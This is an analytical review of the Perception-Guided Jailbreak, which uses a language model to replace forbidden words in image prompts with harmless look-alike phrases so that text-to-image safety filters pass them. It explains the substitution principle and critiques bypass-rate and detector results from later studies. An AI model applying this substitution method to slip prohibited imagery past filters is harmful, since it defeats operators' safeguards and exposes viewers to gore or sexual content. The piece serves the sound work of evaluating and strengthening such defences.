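# The Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ) and text-to-image safety filters

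## How image filters work and how PGJ gets past them

The Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ) is a method for making text-to-image models produce pictures that their operators forbid. These models generate an image from a written description, called a prompt, and most commercial services refuse prompts for gore, sexual content or other prohibited material. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system past such restrictions. In PGJ, a language model replaces the offending words in a prompt that a service would refuse with harmless phrases for things that look similar. The service may then accept the prompt and return a picture that still looks like what the original prompt described.

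*Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, by Huang, Liang and colleagues, proposed PGJ in August 2024 and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI research conference, in April 2025. How much PGJ threatens a particular service depends on which checks the service runs and what each one analyzes.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image service can apply safety measures to a request at three points. The first is the prompt filter, which checks the prompt and can block it before the service makes any image. A prompt that passes goes to the generator. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most research in this area, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. The model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using those numbers to steer each step towards an image that fits the text.

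The operator can build an internal defence into this stage by changing the image model or its generation process to make unsafe images less likely, without refusing the request. A survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, separates defences that edit the model's parameters in advance from those that steer generation while it runs. The image filter comes last, inspecting the finished image and withholding it if necessary. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper proposing its own defence, gives the example of a checker that replaces any picture it flags with a black image.

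Commercial services combine these measures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a setup in which users reach the image model through ChatGPT, which may decline to write a prompt. Classifiers and blocklists check the text, ChatGPT rewrites the request (removing the names of public figures, for instance), and another classifier inspects the resulting image. If that classifier finds the image sexually suggestive, the system can run the prompt again and steer generation away from such content. The system described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) relies more on models that reason about a request. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, trained to consider the intent behind a prompt, then examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a newer card, for Images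 2.6.

Huang and colleagues designed PGJ to evade only the prompt filter. They reasoned that prompt filters are more common and need less computation, because the service generates no image for a refused prompt and can check text in bulk faster than images. Their prompts also got past image filters, which they considered easier to evade, without being designed to do so. That judgement applies to the systems of the time. Zhang and colleagues recount an early finding by Rando and others that Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter checked mainly for sexual content and did not screen for gore. PGJ is not designed to evade a broader image filter.

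### Matching words and matching meanings

The simplest prompt filter compares each word with a list of forbidden ones. Its faults were clear well before PGJ. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reported that Midjourney, an image service, would draw a stethoscope but refused the word "speculum", an ordinary gynaecological instrument. When a request for a "gynecological exam" failed, the user switched to the British spelling and received pictures of naked and injured women. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the outlet that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". A false positive is a harmless prompt or image that a filter blocks. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was already testing automated moderation that would not depend on banned words.

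A filter can instead match by meaning. If "blood" is on its list, it also refuses "gore", because the two words mean nearly the same thing. Huang and colleagues cite Rando and others for this type, although that work concerned an image filter. *Latent Guard* (2024) is a better example. It adds a small trained layer on top of an existing text encoder to place prompts and forbidden concepts in a common space. Training pulls unsafe prompts towards the concepts they contain and pushes safe prompts away. The filter then refuses any prompt within a set distance of a listed concept, and the operator can add concepts later without retraining.

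### What earlier attacks cost

Several attacks had beaten such filters before PGJ, but they had drawbacks. SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to find replacement words. MMA-Diffusion optimises a string of text fragments until it has the effect of the forbidden prompt, and Ring-A-Bell extracts a numerical representation of the forbidden concept and builds a prompt around it. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, which a service can screen for. Huang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score of how improbable a language model finds a text, and got about 880 for SneakyPrompt, 6,500 for MMA-Diffusion and 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell, against 185 for PGJ. DACA, which has a language model break a scene into many innocent descriptions, produces fluent but very long prompts. Some ran past 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than DALL·E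 2 accepts. These four methods needed between one and thirty minutes per prompt, while PGJ took under six seconds. Other attacks sent the target model many queries. Researchers therefore wanted an attack that was both readable and model-free, meaning built without querying the image model under attack. The first request a model-free attack sends to the service is the finished one, so the operator has no run of failed attempts to notice.

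### The PSTSI principle

PGJ's rule for choosing a substitution phrase, the harmless wording that replaces an unsafe word, has the name Perception Similarity and Text Semantic Inconsistency, or PSTSI. The phrase should resemble the unsafe word in appearance and differ from it in meaning. Write δ for the unsafe word and θ for the substitution phrase, P for the space of appearances and S for the space of meanings, and let Sim be a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The principle then reads:

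Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1

The paper's example is a picture of a cup of red liquid. A viewer cannot tell whether the prompt asked for blood or watermelon juice. "Gore" also resembles blood, but it fails the second condition because its meaning is too close to that of "blood".

To illustrate the difference, suppose a service's blocklist contains only the word "blood", and the service refuses any prompt containing a phrase that scores 0.70 or more for similarity in meaning to that word. The scores below are invented.

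| Phrase | Similarity to "blood" in appearance (invented) | Similarity to "blood" in meaning (invented) | Keyword filter | Meaning-based filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blood | 1.00 | 1.00 | refuses | refuses |
| gore | 0.90 | 0.85 | accepts | refuses |
| watermelon juice | 0.90 | 0.10 | accepts | accepts |
| bandage | 0.10 | 0.45 | accepts | accepts |

To catch watermelon juice, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.10. Bandages score higher than watermelon juice, so the filter would block them, and much else that belongs in a hospital, well before that point. Better calibration would not help much, because the attacker chose the phrase for its distance in meaning from the word it replaces.

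The formula is a specification, and PGJ computes neither score. *AEGIS*, by a separate team (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), made the idea testable. It classes PGJ as a "visual synonym attack" and compares three prompts: the explicit one, the substitute and a harmless control. The text encoder must place the substitute closer to the control than to the explicit prompt by a fixed margin, while the substitute's image must move away from the control's image and towards the explicit one. When the team traced such prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's internal state at first resembled that for harmless prompts and turned towards that for explicit ones only in the intermediate steps. The unsafe content therefore took shape after a prompt filter would have finished running.

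The first condition of PGJ's principle requires a picture that looks like the forbidden thing, and image filters examine appearance. Even a substitution phrase that meets this condition perfectly therefore doesn't help against a filter that judges pictures as people do.

PGJ uses a trick that others had described before. Ten months before the PGJ paper, OpenAI described "visual synonyms", benign words that yield content the company wants to moderate. It concluded that they expose a weakness in input checks and call for several layers of protection. Zhang and colleagues report that Ba and colleagues had also already asked a language model for substitutes that look like the forbidden thing. Huang and colleagues present PGJ as, to their knowledge, the first jailbreak of text-to-image models guided by human perception. It added an explicit rule and a quick, general procedure for applying it.

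### Two steps, and one misunderstanding

A language model carries out both steps of the procedure. It first picks out the words that make a prompt unsafe. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 because its safety training had taught it to recognise harmful content, so the training that helps a model refuse bad requests also helps an attacker find the words to change. The model then replaces each of those words with a substitution phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The method relies on language models having learned a good deal about the colour and shape of things, even though they are trained largely on text.

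The second step failed at first. The researchers asked GPT-4 for words with a similar visual effect but a different meaning, and it interpreted "visual" as the appearance of the words on the page. It returned words spelled almost the same as the unsafe ones, but they named things that looked nothing like what the unsafe words described, so the resulting image was safe. After the researchers explained what kind of similarity they meant, the model's suggestions produced the images they wanted.

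Some of those suggestions fit the PSTSI principle poorly. In the paper's example of the corrected version working, "altercation" replaces "murder". An altercation may be two people shouting, which does not look like a murder, and the words are close in meaning because both describe violent or near-violent conflict. "Altercation" is closer to a euphemism than to a look-alike, and the image probably turned out violent because the rest of the sentence still suggested violence. Other replacements in the paper follow the same pattern, especially in its discrimination and privacy categories, where the harm lies in how people treat one another and has no colour or texture to imitate.

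In practice, PGJ mixes two techniques, look-alikes and euphemisms. A filter that measures meaning can hardly detect a look-alike from an unrelated field. A euphemism is closer in meaning to the forbidden word, so a stricter threshold might catch it, but would also refuse some legitimate pictures of quarrels. A euphemism may also produce a milder picture than the forbidden word would.

### Why not block the substitutes?

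Huang and colleagues argue that a service cannot counter PGJ by adding the substitution phrases to its blocklist, because it would then refuse harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a man drinking watermelon juice on a beach. The *AEGIS* paper adds that nobody can list every look-alike in advance, since attackers can keep inventing new ones.

The argument is sound against a list of single words or phrases, but it shows that blocking everyday phrases has drawbacks, not that it is impossible. Services have done it. In March 2024, after the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained publicly about violent and sexual output from the company's Copilot image generator, Microsoft blocked several everyday phrases that had led to such pictures, including "pro choice" and "pro life", as The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported. Anyone illustrating an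 article on abortion politics could no longer use either term, while the tool still produced violent car-crash scenes. The ban had both of the expected drawbacks: it blocked innocent requests and covered only the phrases that someone had already found. A company under pressure may still impose such a ban, and for a rare phrase with few innocent uses, doing so could even be reasonable.

The argument does not apply to all prompt filters. A blocklist treats "watermelon juice" the same way wherever it occurs, whereas a language model can use the whole sentence to detect that the juice is out of place in a fight scene. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as this kind of filter, it missed 43.8% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 12.2% of the originals. That is a serious loss of accuracy, but the model still detected more than half of the rewritten prompts before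 any image filter ran.

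## What the original tests measured and found

Huang and colleagues tested PGJ on six text-to-image models: OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, Zhipu AI's CogView3, Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang, Tencent's Hunyuan, and SDXL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. They class SDXL as open and the other five as commercial. Anyone can download SDXL and choose which checks to run with it, if any.

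### A thousand prompts written by GPT-4

Earlier prompt collections were small and unbalanced in content, and they contained duplicates, so the team had GPT-4 write a new one with 200 sentences in each of five categories: discrimination, illegal activity, sexual content, privacy violations and violence. PGJ rewrote all 1,000. The comparison with four earlier attacks (MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, DACA and Ring-A-Bell) used only 100 prompts, 20 from each category, because most of those attacks take so long to produce a prompt.

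The categories are equal in size, so no one kind of content dominates the averages, but some of the requests are mild. One published example describes a shop turning a customer away over religious dress, which a newspaper could reasonably want to illustrate. The researchers report no trial of the unaltered prompts on the six models, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000 a service would have accepted anyway. A score of 0.95 is much less impressive if the service would have accepted half of the originals than if it would have refused them all.

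Most of the systems have since changed or disappeared. Both DALL·E models left OpenAI's developer API on 12 May 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. The DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT was due to follow on 30 August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. DALL·E 3 may still be available in Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's undated product page, *Bing Image Creator*, lists it as an option, although Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* names the company's own model as the default there. Zhipu AI lists CogView-3-Flash, which may not be the version tested. Alibaba's Wanxiang is now at version 2.7, which launched in April (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). SDXL still works for anyone who has the files. It is unclear whether Tencent still offers the tested version of Hunyuan.

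The language models used in the attack are also dated. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and one version of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Nobody can now repeat the full experiment exactly, and its results apply to the services as they were around 2024.

### What the four scores count

The score that Huang and colleagues call the "attack success rate" is the share of attack prompts that get past the safety checks. It takes no account of what the image shows, so "bypass rate" is a better name. An attack success rate in the stricter sense also requires an image judged unsafe. Take N attack prompts, of which A pass the checks and U both pass and yield an unsafe image:

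bypass rate = A / N

attack success rate = U / N

The number of unsafe images can't exceed the number of prompts that pass, so the bypass rate is only an upper limit on the attack success rate. In a hypothetical test where 90 of 100 prompts pass and 45 of the resulting images are unsafe, the bypass rate is 0.90 and the attack success rate is 0.45.

The researchers define a jailbreak as an attack prompt that passes the checks and produces an image with similar content to the one the original prompt would have produced. The bypass rate measures only whether the prompt passes. To measure similarity, they used a separate score called semantic consistency. BLIP, a model that can describe pictures in words, extracts the content of each image, and software scores how well that content matches the original request. The team reports no human rating of the images.

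PGJ averaged about 0.33 for semantic consistency across the six models, the same as MMA-Diffusion and slightly above Ring-A-Bell. Huang and colleagues take values above 0.3 to mean that the images are basically consistent with the original requests. This threshold is hard to assess because they give no scores for images made from the original prompts or for unrelated images. An image can also match everything in a request except the part that makes it unsafe. For example, a picture of an unhurt man in a kitchen matches most of a request for a bloodied man in a kitchen.

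The other two scores have little to do with safety. Perplexity measures how natural the prompts are. The Inception Score measures the variety of the images. It rises when a classifier confidently recognises each picture and the pictures fall into many different classes. PGJ had the highest average Inception Score, 5.55 against 5.27 for MMA-Diffusion, but a varied set of harmless pictures could score just as well.

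When a commercial service returned a picture, any image filter it ran had also let that picture through. The researchers take this as evidence that image filters are vulnerable. To support that conclusion, they would need to know how many of the pictures were unsafe, since a filter that passes a harmless picture has worked correctly. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts, so some of the prompts it accepted may have reached the generator in a milder form.

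### PGJ against four earlier attacks

On the 100 shared prompts, PGJ had the highest average bypass rate, 0.915.

| Attack | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 | CogView3 | SDXL | Tongyi Wanxiang | Hunyuan | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGJ | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.915 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| DACA | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
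| Ring-A-Bell | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Every attack scored 1.00 on SDXL, including those whose prompts are mostly gibberish, so the SDXL scores don't help compare the attacks. The model most likely ran without a working prompt filter. Leaving SDXL out lowers PGJ's average to 0.90 and SneakyPrompt's to 0.45 but doesn't change the ranking.

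DACA's average is misleading because poor results on two models, DALL·E 2 and Hunyuan, pull it down. Huang and colleagues attribute those results to DACA's overlong prompts (Hunyuan accepts only 256 tokens). On the other four models, DACA averaged 0.91 and PGJ 0.90, and DACA beat PGJ on DALL·E 3. PGJ's shorter prompts and greater speed are useful to an attacker, but these figures don't show that its prompts are harder for filters to detect than DACA's.

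PGJ's lead over MMA-Diffusion comes mainly from the two OpenAI models. On the three Chinese services, the gap was at most 0.08, and with 100 prompts, chance could explain it on at least two of them.

### Which content got through

The larger test, with all 1,000 prompts, gives bypass rates for each category.

| Category | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 | CogView3 | SDXL | Tongyi Wanxiang | Hunyuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
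| Discrimination | 0.985 | 0.910 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Illegal activity | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Sexual content | 0.570 | 0.605 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Privacy violations | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Violence | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PGJ had the most trouble with sexual content on both OpenAI models, which refused about four in ten of those prompts. The researchers found that the rival attacks also did worst in this category. DALL·E 3 also refused more than a fifth of the violent prompts. The high success rates for discrimination and privacy may have little to do with PGJ, since a service that hardly screens for such scenes would have accepted many of the original prompts too.

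Results also differed between the two tests. Tongyi Wanxiang refused five of the 100 PGJ prompts in the comparison and none of the 1,000 in the larger test. DALL·E 3's overall rate rose from 0.72 to 0.84, more than chance would easily explain if the 100 were a random sample of the 1,000. The services may have changed their filters between the tests, or PGJ may have produced different rewrites. Huang and colleagues do not discuss the difference, but it suggests that any single figure is accurate only to within perhaps ten points.

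The choice of language model mattered more than the paper suggests. The team repeated the DALL·E 3 test with three models writing the substitutions and described the results as similar. But for sexual content, the bypass rate was 0.485 with GPT-3.5, 0.605 with GPT-4o and 0.795 with Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba's language model. DALL·E 3 accepted 97 of 200 prompts written with GPT-3.5 and 159 of 200 written with Tongyi Qianwen, a difference far too large to be chance. For violence, the rates ranged from 0.645 to 0.855.

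Semantic consistency moved in the opposite direction. For sexual content it fell from 0.375 with GPT-3.5 to 0.352 with GPT-4o and 0.335 with Tongyi Qianwen, which had the lowest value in all five categories. The differences are small, but they are consistent with Tongyi Qianwen getting more prompts accepted partly by straying further from the original request. That would raise the bypass rate but might not raise the attack success rate. Some of its prompts were also less natural. Those in the privacy category had a perplexity of about 850, close to SneakyPrompt's.

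### GPT-4o as a prompt filter

Only one experiment compares the prompts before and after rewriting. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short instruction to check both versions of all 1,000 prompts for violence, hate speech, self-harm, illegal activity, explicit sexual content, misinformation or anything else harmful. Its miss rate rose from 12.2% for the original prompts to 43.8% for the rewritten ones, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that PGJ's substitutions hide harmful content from a filter.

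Even so, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given a few lines of instruction, caught 562 of the 1,000 rewritten prompts. That is more than three times the roughly 164 that DALL·E 3, the strictest of the six models, refused in the main test.

If both sets of figures refer to the same attack prompts, a service that used GPT-4o in front of DALL·E 3 would have let through between 27% and 44% of them, depending on how far the two models' refusals overlap. The figure would be 27% if the refusals overlap as little as possible, and 44% if GPT-4o refuses every prompt that DALL·E 3 would have refused.

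In the test of different language models, the GPT-4o results are identical to the main DALL·E 3 results, so both probably come from the same prompts. GPT-4o therefore presumably wrote the main set of substitutions, even though the method description names GPT-4. In that case GPT-4o was checking its own rewrites, and a different model might have caught more or fewer of them.

The researchers ran no harmless prompts through GPT-4o, so its false positive rate is unknown. This gap is more serious for anyone thinking of copying the check, because even a filter that refused every prompt would have caught all 1,000.

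### When a picture only resembles something forbidden

Some of PGJ's images will, strictly speaking, show watermelon juice rather than blood, but there is a good case for counting them as successes. Viewers respond to what they see, even though no generated picture contains real blood and the blood in a horror film is usually syrup. Once someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere with their own caption, viewers can't see the prompt. If a service forbids gore because of its effect on people, a convincing imitation breaks the rule as much as an image made by asking for blood directly.

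The case is weaker where the offence depends on the story behind the picture. A picture of people carrying boxes out of a warehouse could show a burglary or an ordinary shift. A generated picture of someone filming an invented stranger through a window depicts a violation of privacy without committing one. In these categories, much of what made the request objectionable was in the original wording, and once PGJ has replaced it, the picture may contain nothing that a policy would forbid. Counting such an image as a success would measure the attacker's intent rather than the service's output.

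A fairer test would show each image, without its prompt, to people applying the service's own policy, and count the attack as successful only if they would withhold the image. Juice that passes for blood in a stabbing scene would then count, but the warehouse probably wouldn't. Semantic consistency can't replace this test because it compares the image with a request, not with a policy. Huang and colleagues print ten sample images, two from each category, with the unsafe parts masked. These show the kind of image PGJ can produce, but because the researchers chose them, they don't show how often it does.

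## Testing a system against PGJ, and what later tests found

The original tests left two questions open: how many of PGJ's pictures were unsafe, and how many of the original prompts the services would have accepted anyway. To answer both for a particular service, a tester would need to:

1. choose prompts known to yield unsafe images when nothing stops them;
2. run those prompts unaltered, as a control, before running PGJ's versions;
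3. name the filter and measure its false positive rate;
4. make several images from each prompt;
5. judge the images against the service's policy;
6. have people check the judge's verdicts, including some of the images it passed as safe.

None of the five later studies discussed below takes all six steps, but each is useful for some of them.

### Prompts and a control

Collections of "harmful" prompts contain many harmless ones, which inflate an attack's bypass rate. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts. The labelers classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems.

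For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made four images from each candidate prompt with two recent models, and people discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended unsafe content. That left 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older model they used for testing attacks, produced an unsafe image for only 79% of these prompts with no filter running, so an attack's success rate on that model should be compared with 79%, not 100%.

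For the attack test, the team took 50 prompts from each category, 700 in all, and made two images per prompt. An attack succeeded if an automatic judge classified at least one image as unsafe.

| Checks in place | Unsafe-image rate, no attack | Unsafe-image rate, PGJ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Image filter, strongest on sexual content | 0.67 | 0.75 |
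| Q16, an image filter strongest on violent and disturbing content | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.05 |

In the third row, PGJ's 0.75 is only eight points above the control. The filter let most of those images through without any attack, because it hardly reacts to anything but sexual content. PGJ also added eight points under the text classifier, where much of the 0.19 came from requests for logos and cartoon characters, which such classifiers aren't designed to catch. With all four checks running, PGJ succeeded with about 35 of the 700 prompts, compared with one when the prompts were unaltered.

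PGJ made the most difference against the keyword list, even though the list includes "red liquid" and "white powder", the kind of everyday phrase that Huang and colleagues advised against blocking. Blocking them may have helped, since PGJ's rate for bloody images was only 0.10, less than half its average. But the list also contains "liquid", "cash", "store" and "dark", so it would refuse many ordinary prompts, and the team reports no false positive rate for it. The team also built the list from the benchmark's own prompts, so the 0.02 in the control overstates how well the list works. It would probably miss more on prompts from elsewhere.

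### Why one classifier passed 8% and another 61%

*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PGJ on 400 sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal prompts. Only 8% of the rewritten prompts got past a text classifier. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) used 150 prompts, 120 of them sexual, and found that 61% got past DistilBert-NSFW, also a small text classifier, while 37% got past ShieldGemma, a filter based on a language model.

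One reason for the gap is that the first classifier is stricter. Jin and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two classifiers on a common set of prompts. The first flagged 83% of the harmful prompts and 14.6% of the harmless ones, while DistilBert-NSFW flagged 63% and 2.2%. The first classifier's better result against PGJ therefore comes with more than six times as many false positives, which a commercial service might not accept.

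The prompts differed as well. The metaphor study took its 400 from I2P, but the researchers hand-picked fluent, explicit ones, and the classifier flagged 96% of them before any rewriting. About 4% would therefore have passed anyway, and PGJ raised this to 8%. In prompts that explicit, the words PGJ leaves unchanged may be enough to reveal the request. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their 150 prompts passed unaltered. In the test by Jin and colleagues, DistilBert-NSFW missed about a quarter of unaltered sexual prompts, so a fair part of the 61% may not be due to PGJ.

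A third difference is the language model that wrote the substitution phrases. According to their appendix, Li and colleagues ran the official PGJ code with its default settings but used GPT-5.4, a much newer model than the original GPT-4. The metaphor study used an unnamed commercial model. In the original tests, changing the language model moved DALL·E 3's bypass rate for sexual content by 31 points, so the choice of model could matter a lot. No study has separated the three causes, and neither 8% nor 61% is a safe guess for a different filter.

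Two filters built to resist attacks did worse than the ordinary classifier. In the metaphor study, 78% of PGJ's prompts passed GuardT2I and all passed Latent Guard. Without a control for either filter, it is hard to tell whether PGJ defeats Latent Guard completely or Latent Guard was too lenient at that setting to block much of anything.

The false positive rate matters just as much for language models used as filters. In the original tests, GPT-4o caught 56% of PGJ's prompts, but it wasn't tested on harmless ones. Jin and colleagues later ran that test, and GPT-4o refused 55% of the harmless prompts, or 29% when its instructions included examples. The smaller GPT-4o-mini refused 14% and 7%, respectively. Jin and colleagues' instructions also covered copyright and famous people, which harmless image prompts often mention, so the shorter instructions in the PGJ paper may have caused fewer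 false positives.

### How many images to make

A prompt that gives a harmless picture once may give an unsafe one the next time. This effect is clearest in Li and colleagues' test of GPT-image-2, an OpenAI model available as an online service. PGJ got 78% of its prompts through. According to one automatic detector, 2% led to an unsafe picture when the researchers made one image per prompt, and 20% did when they made four.

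These percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the test apparently used 45 prompts. On that reading, 35 prompts passed, one gave an unsafe picture with a single image, and nine did with four images. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a small sample, has these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

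| Result on GPT-image-2 | Prompts | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the checks | 35 of 45 | 78% | 64–87% |
| Unsafe picture, one image made | 1 of 45 | 2% | 0.4–12% |
| Unsafe picture, four images made | 9 of 45 | 20% | 11–34% |

The last two rows are more consistent than they look. If each image has the same independent chance q of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe image in four is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. That chance is 20% when q is 5.4%. At the same q, we would expect two or three unsafe images among 45 single images, so getting only one could easily be chance. The four-image figure is the relevant one for a service that returns several images at a time or lets users retry freely.

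### Judging the images

Most of these studies use software to judge the images, and the choice of software can completely change the result. Jin and colleagues compared several detectors on about 11,400 AI-generated images that people had labelled.

| Automatic judge | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 2.9% |
| Multi-headed detector | 54% | 4.2% |
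| Q16 | 41% | 6.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4% | 0.3% |

Detection rates vary widely between kinds of content, which averages don't show. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Q16 recognised 89% of bloody images but only 11% of sexually explicit ones, while a detector trained on sexual content recognised 2% of the bloody images and 98% of the sexually explicit ones. The paper's own judge, a model that can interpret images, did much better, averaging 92%. For each prompt, it was given a description of the unsafe content to look for. A judge like this suits PGJ because it examines the image and doesn't need the attacker's wording.

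However, that 92% and the roughly 90% that the metaphor study reports for its own judge both appear to cover only images known to be unsafe. A judge that called every image unsafe would score 100% on such a test.

False alarms matter more when a tester makes several images per prompt, because one false alarm is enough to count the whole prompt as a success. By the same formula for four images, Q16's false alarm rate of 6.4% gives a prompt that yields four harmless pictures a 23% chance of being counted as a success. At that rate, the 35 prompts that passed GPT-image-2's checks would produce about eight false successes, compared with the ten successes Q16 reported in total. For the multi-headed detector, which appears to be the one behind the nine successes above, the same calculation gives five or six false successes.

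Most of PGJ's apparent successes on GPT-image-2 could therefore be false alarms. The calculation is rough, because images from the same prompt resemble each other, so a detector that misjudges one will tend to misjudge the others. Both detectors also miss about half of all unsafe images, which would make the true rate higher than the reported one. Someone would have to check the images to know how many are actually unsafe.

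### Checking the judge against people

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, people checked some of the images. It is also the only one of the five studies that doesn't promote its own attack, so Jin and colleagues had no interest in making PGJ look weak. They ran PGJ on 400 prompts against seven open image models, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, the multi-headed detector as the image filter and GPT-4o as the judge. Depending on the model, 50% to 52% of the prompts got past both filters, but only 1.75% to 6% of the 400 also produced an image that GPT-4o judged unsafe. After human checking, 1.25% to 5.5% remained. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 207 prompts passed both filters, GPT-4o judged 23 of the resulting images unsafe, and human reviewers agreed on 22.

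According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, five annotators labelled images by majority vote, but an attack counted as human-verified only if GPT-4o had already classified the image as unsafe. The annotators could therefore lower the figure but not raise it. GPT-4o misses about 14% of unsafe images, so the true number might be about 25 rather than 22, which is still a small fraction of 207.

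The prompt filter performed much worse than this low success rate suggests. GPT-4o-mini missed about a fifth of the unaltered harmful prompts in the larger collection that the 400 came from, and at least half after PGJ rewrote them. The original paper found a similar drop in detection for GPT-4o. PGJ hides harmful requests from language models, but most of the prompts that get past the filter don't lead to a harmful picture.

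People and software often disagree about what is unsafe. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a paper on training safer image and text models, had three annotators review each of 1,000 generated images, and their combined verdict matched the automatic label 81% of the time. A gap of a few points between two filters is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

People also disagree with one another, and a test should report how often. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

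κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of newer image generators, two annotators had a kappa of 0.786 when labelling images to choose a safety classifier. In another task they agreed on 89.6% of the labels, but kappa was 0.719 because they would have agreed on about 63% by chance.

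### Combined filters, internal defences and DALL·E 3

Three of the studies ran a prompt filter and an image filter together, and in all three PGJ succeeded about 5% of the time or less. The rate was 5% in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 4% or 5% in the metaphor study, depending on the judge, and at most 6% in *JailbreakDiffBench*. The first two are not fully independent because they share several authors, who also propose a rival attack. But the studies used different enough prompts, filters and judges that their agreement is still some evidence.

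Systems with only a prompt filter did worse against PGJ. Li and colleagues tested three open image models, generating four images per prompt. PGJ succeeded on 21% to 29% of prompts with DistilBert-NSFW as the filter and on 13% to 19% with ShieldGemma. But a prompt filter can work well without an image filter. In the metaphor study, the strict text classifier alone held PGJ's success rate to 7%.

The metaphor study also tested six internal defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It gives no PGJ result for the unprotected model, but Latent Guard stopped none of PGJ's prompts, so the result with Latent Guard can serve as the unprotected result.

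| Defence | Success rate, image classifiers | Success rate, multimodal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None in effect (Latent Guard) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Safree | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MACE | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| SLD-Strong | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| SafeGen-Strong | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| SLD-Max | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| SafeGen-Max | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Every internal defence helped, but none would be enough alone, because PGJ still succeeded between a third and half of the time against even the best.

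Later results for DALL·E 3 contradict each other. In the metaphor study, 22 of 40 PGJ prompts passed and 18 gave an image judged unsafe, a success rate of 45% (95% interval 31% to 60%). *RISE* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against newer image models, reports 0%.

*RISE* had to rebuild part of PGJ because GPT-4 now refuses to write the substitutions. It used a version of the open model Qwen3-32B without safety training, and took some of its prompts from a set of 200 used in earlier jailbreak research. *RISE* cites a 96% success rate on SDXL, close to the 100% in the original paper, as evidence that its version works. But that 100% was a bypass rate that every attack in the original comparison reached, so a poor copy of PGJ could have done as well.

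The 0% may therefore reflect weaker substitutions, harder prompts or a stricter DALL·E 3. Neither study reports a control with unaltered prompts for DALL·E 3, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

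## Choosing defences and counting their cost

Few of the requests a public image service receives are attacks, so a defence mostly inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service gets a million prompts a day, 0.1% of them are attacks, and its prompt filter blocks 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. Each day the filter would block 900 attacks (1,000 × 0.90) and 9,990 harmless prompts (999,000 × 0.01), so only about one in twelve of the blocked prompts would be an attack.

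Those numbers are invented, and many real filters would do worse.

### Prompt filters

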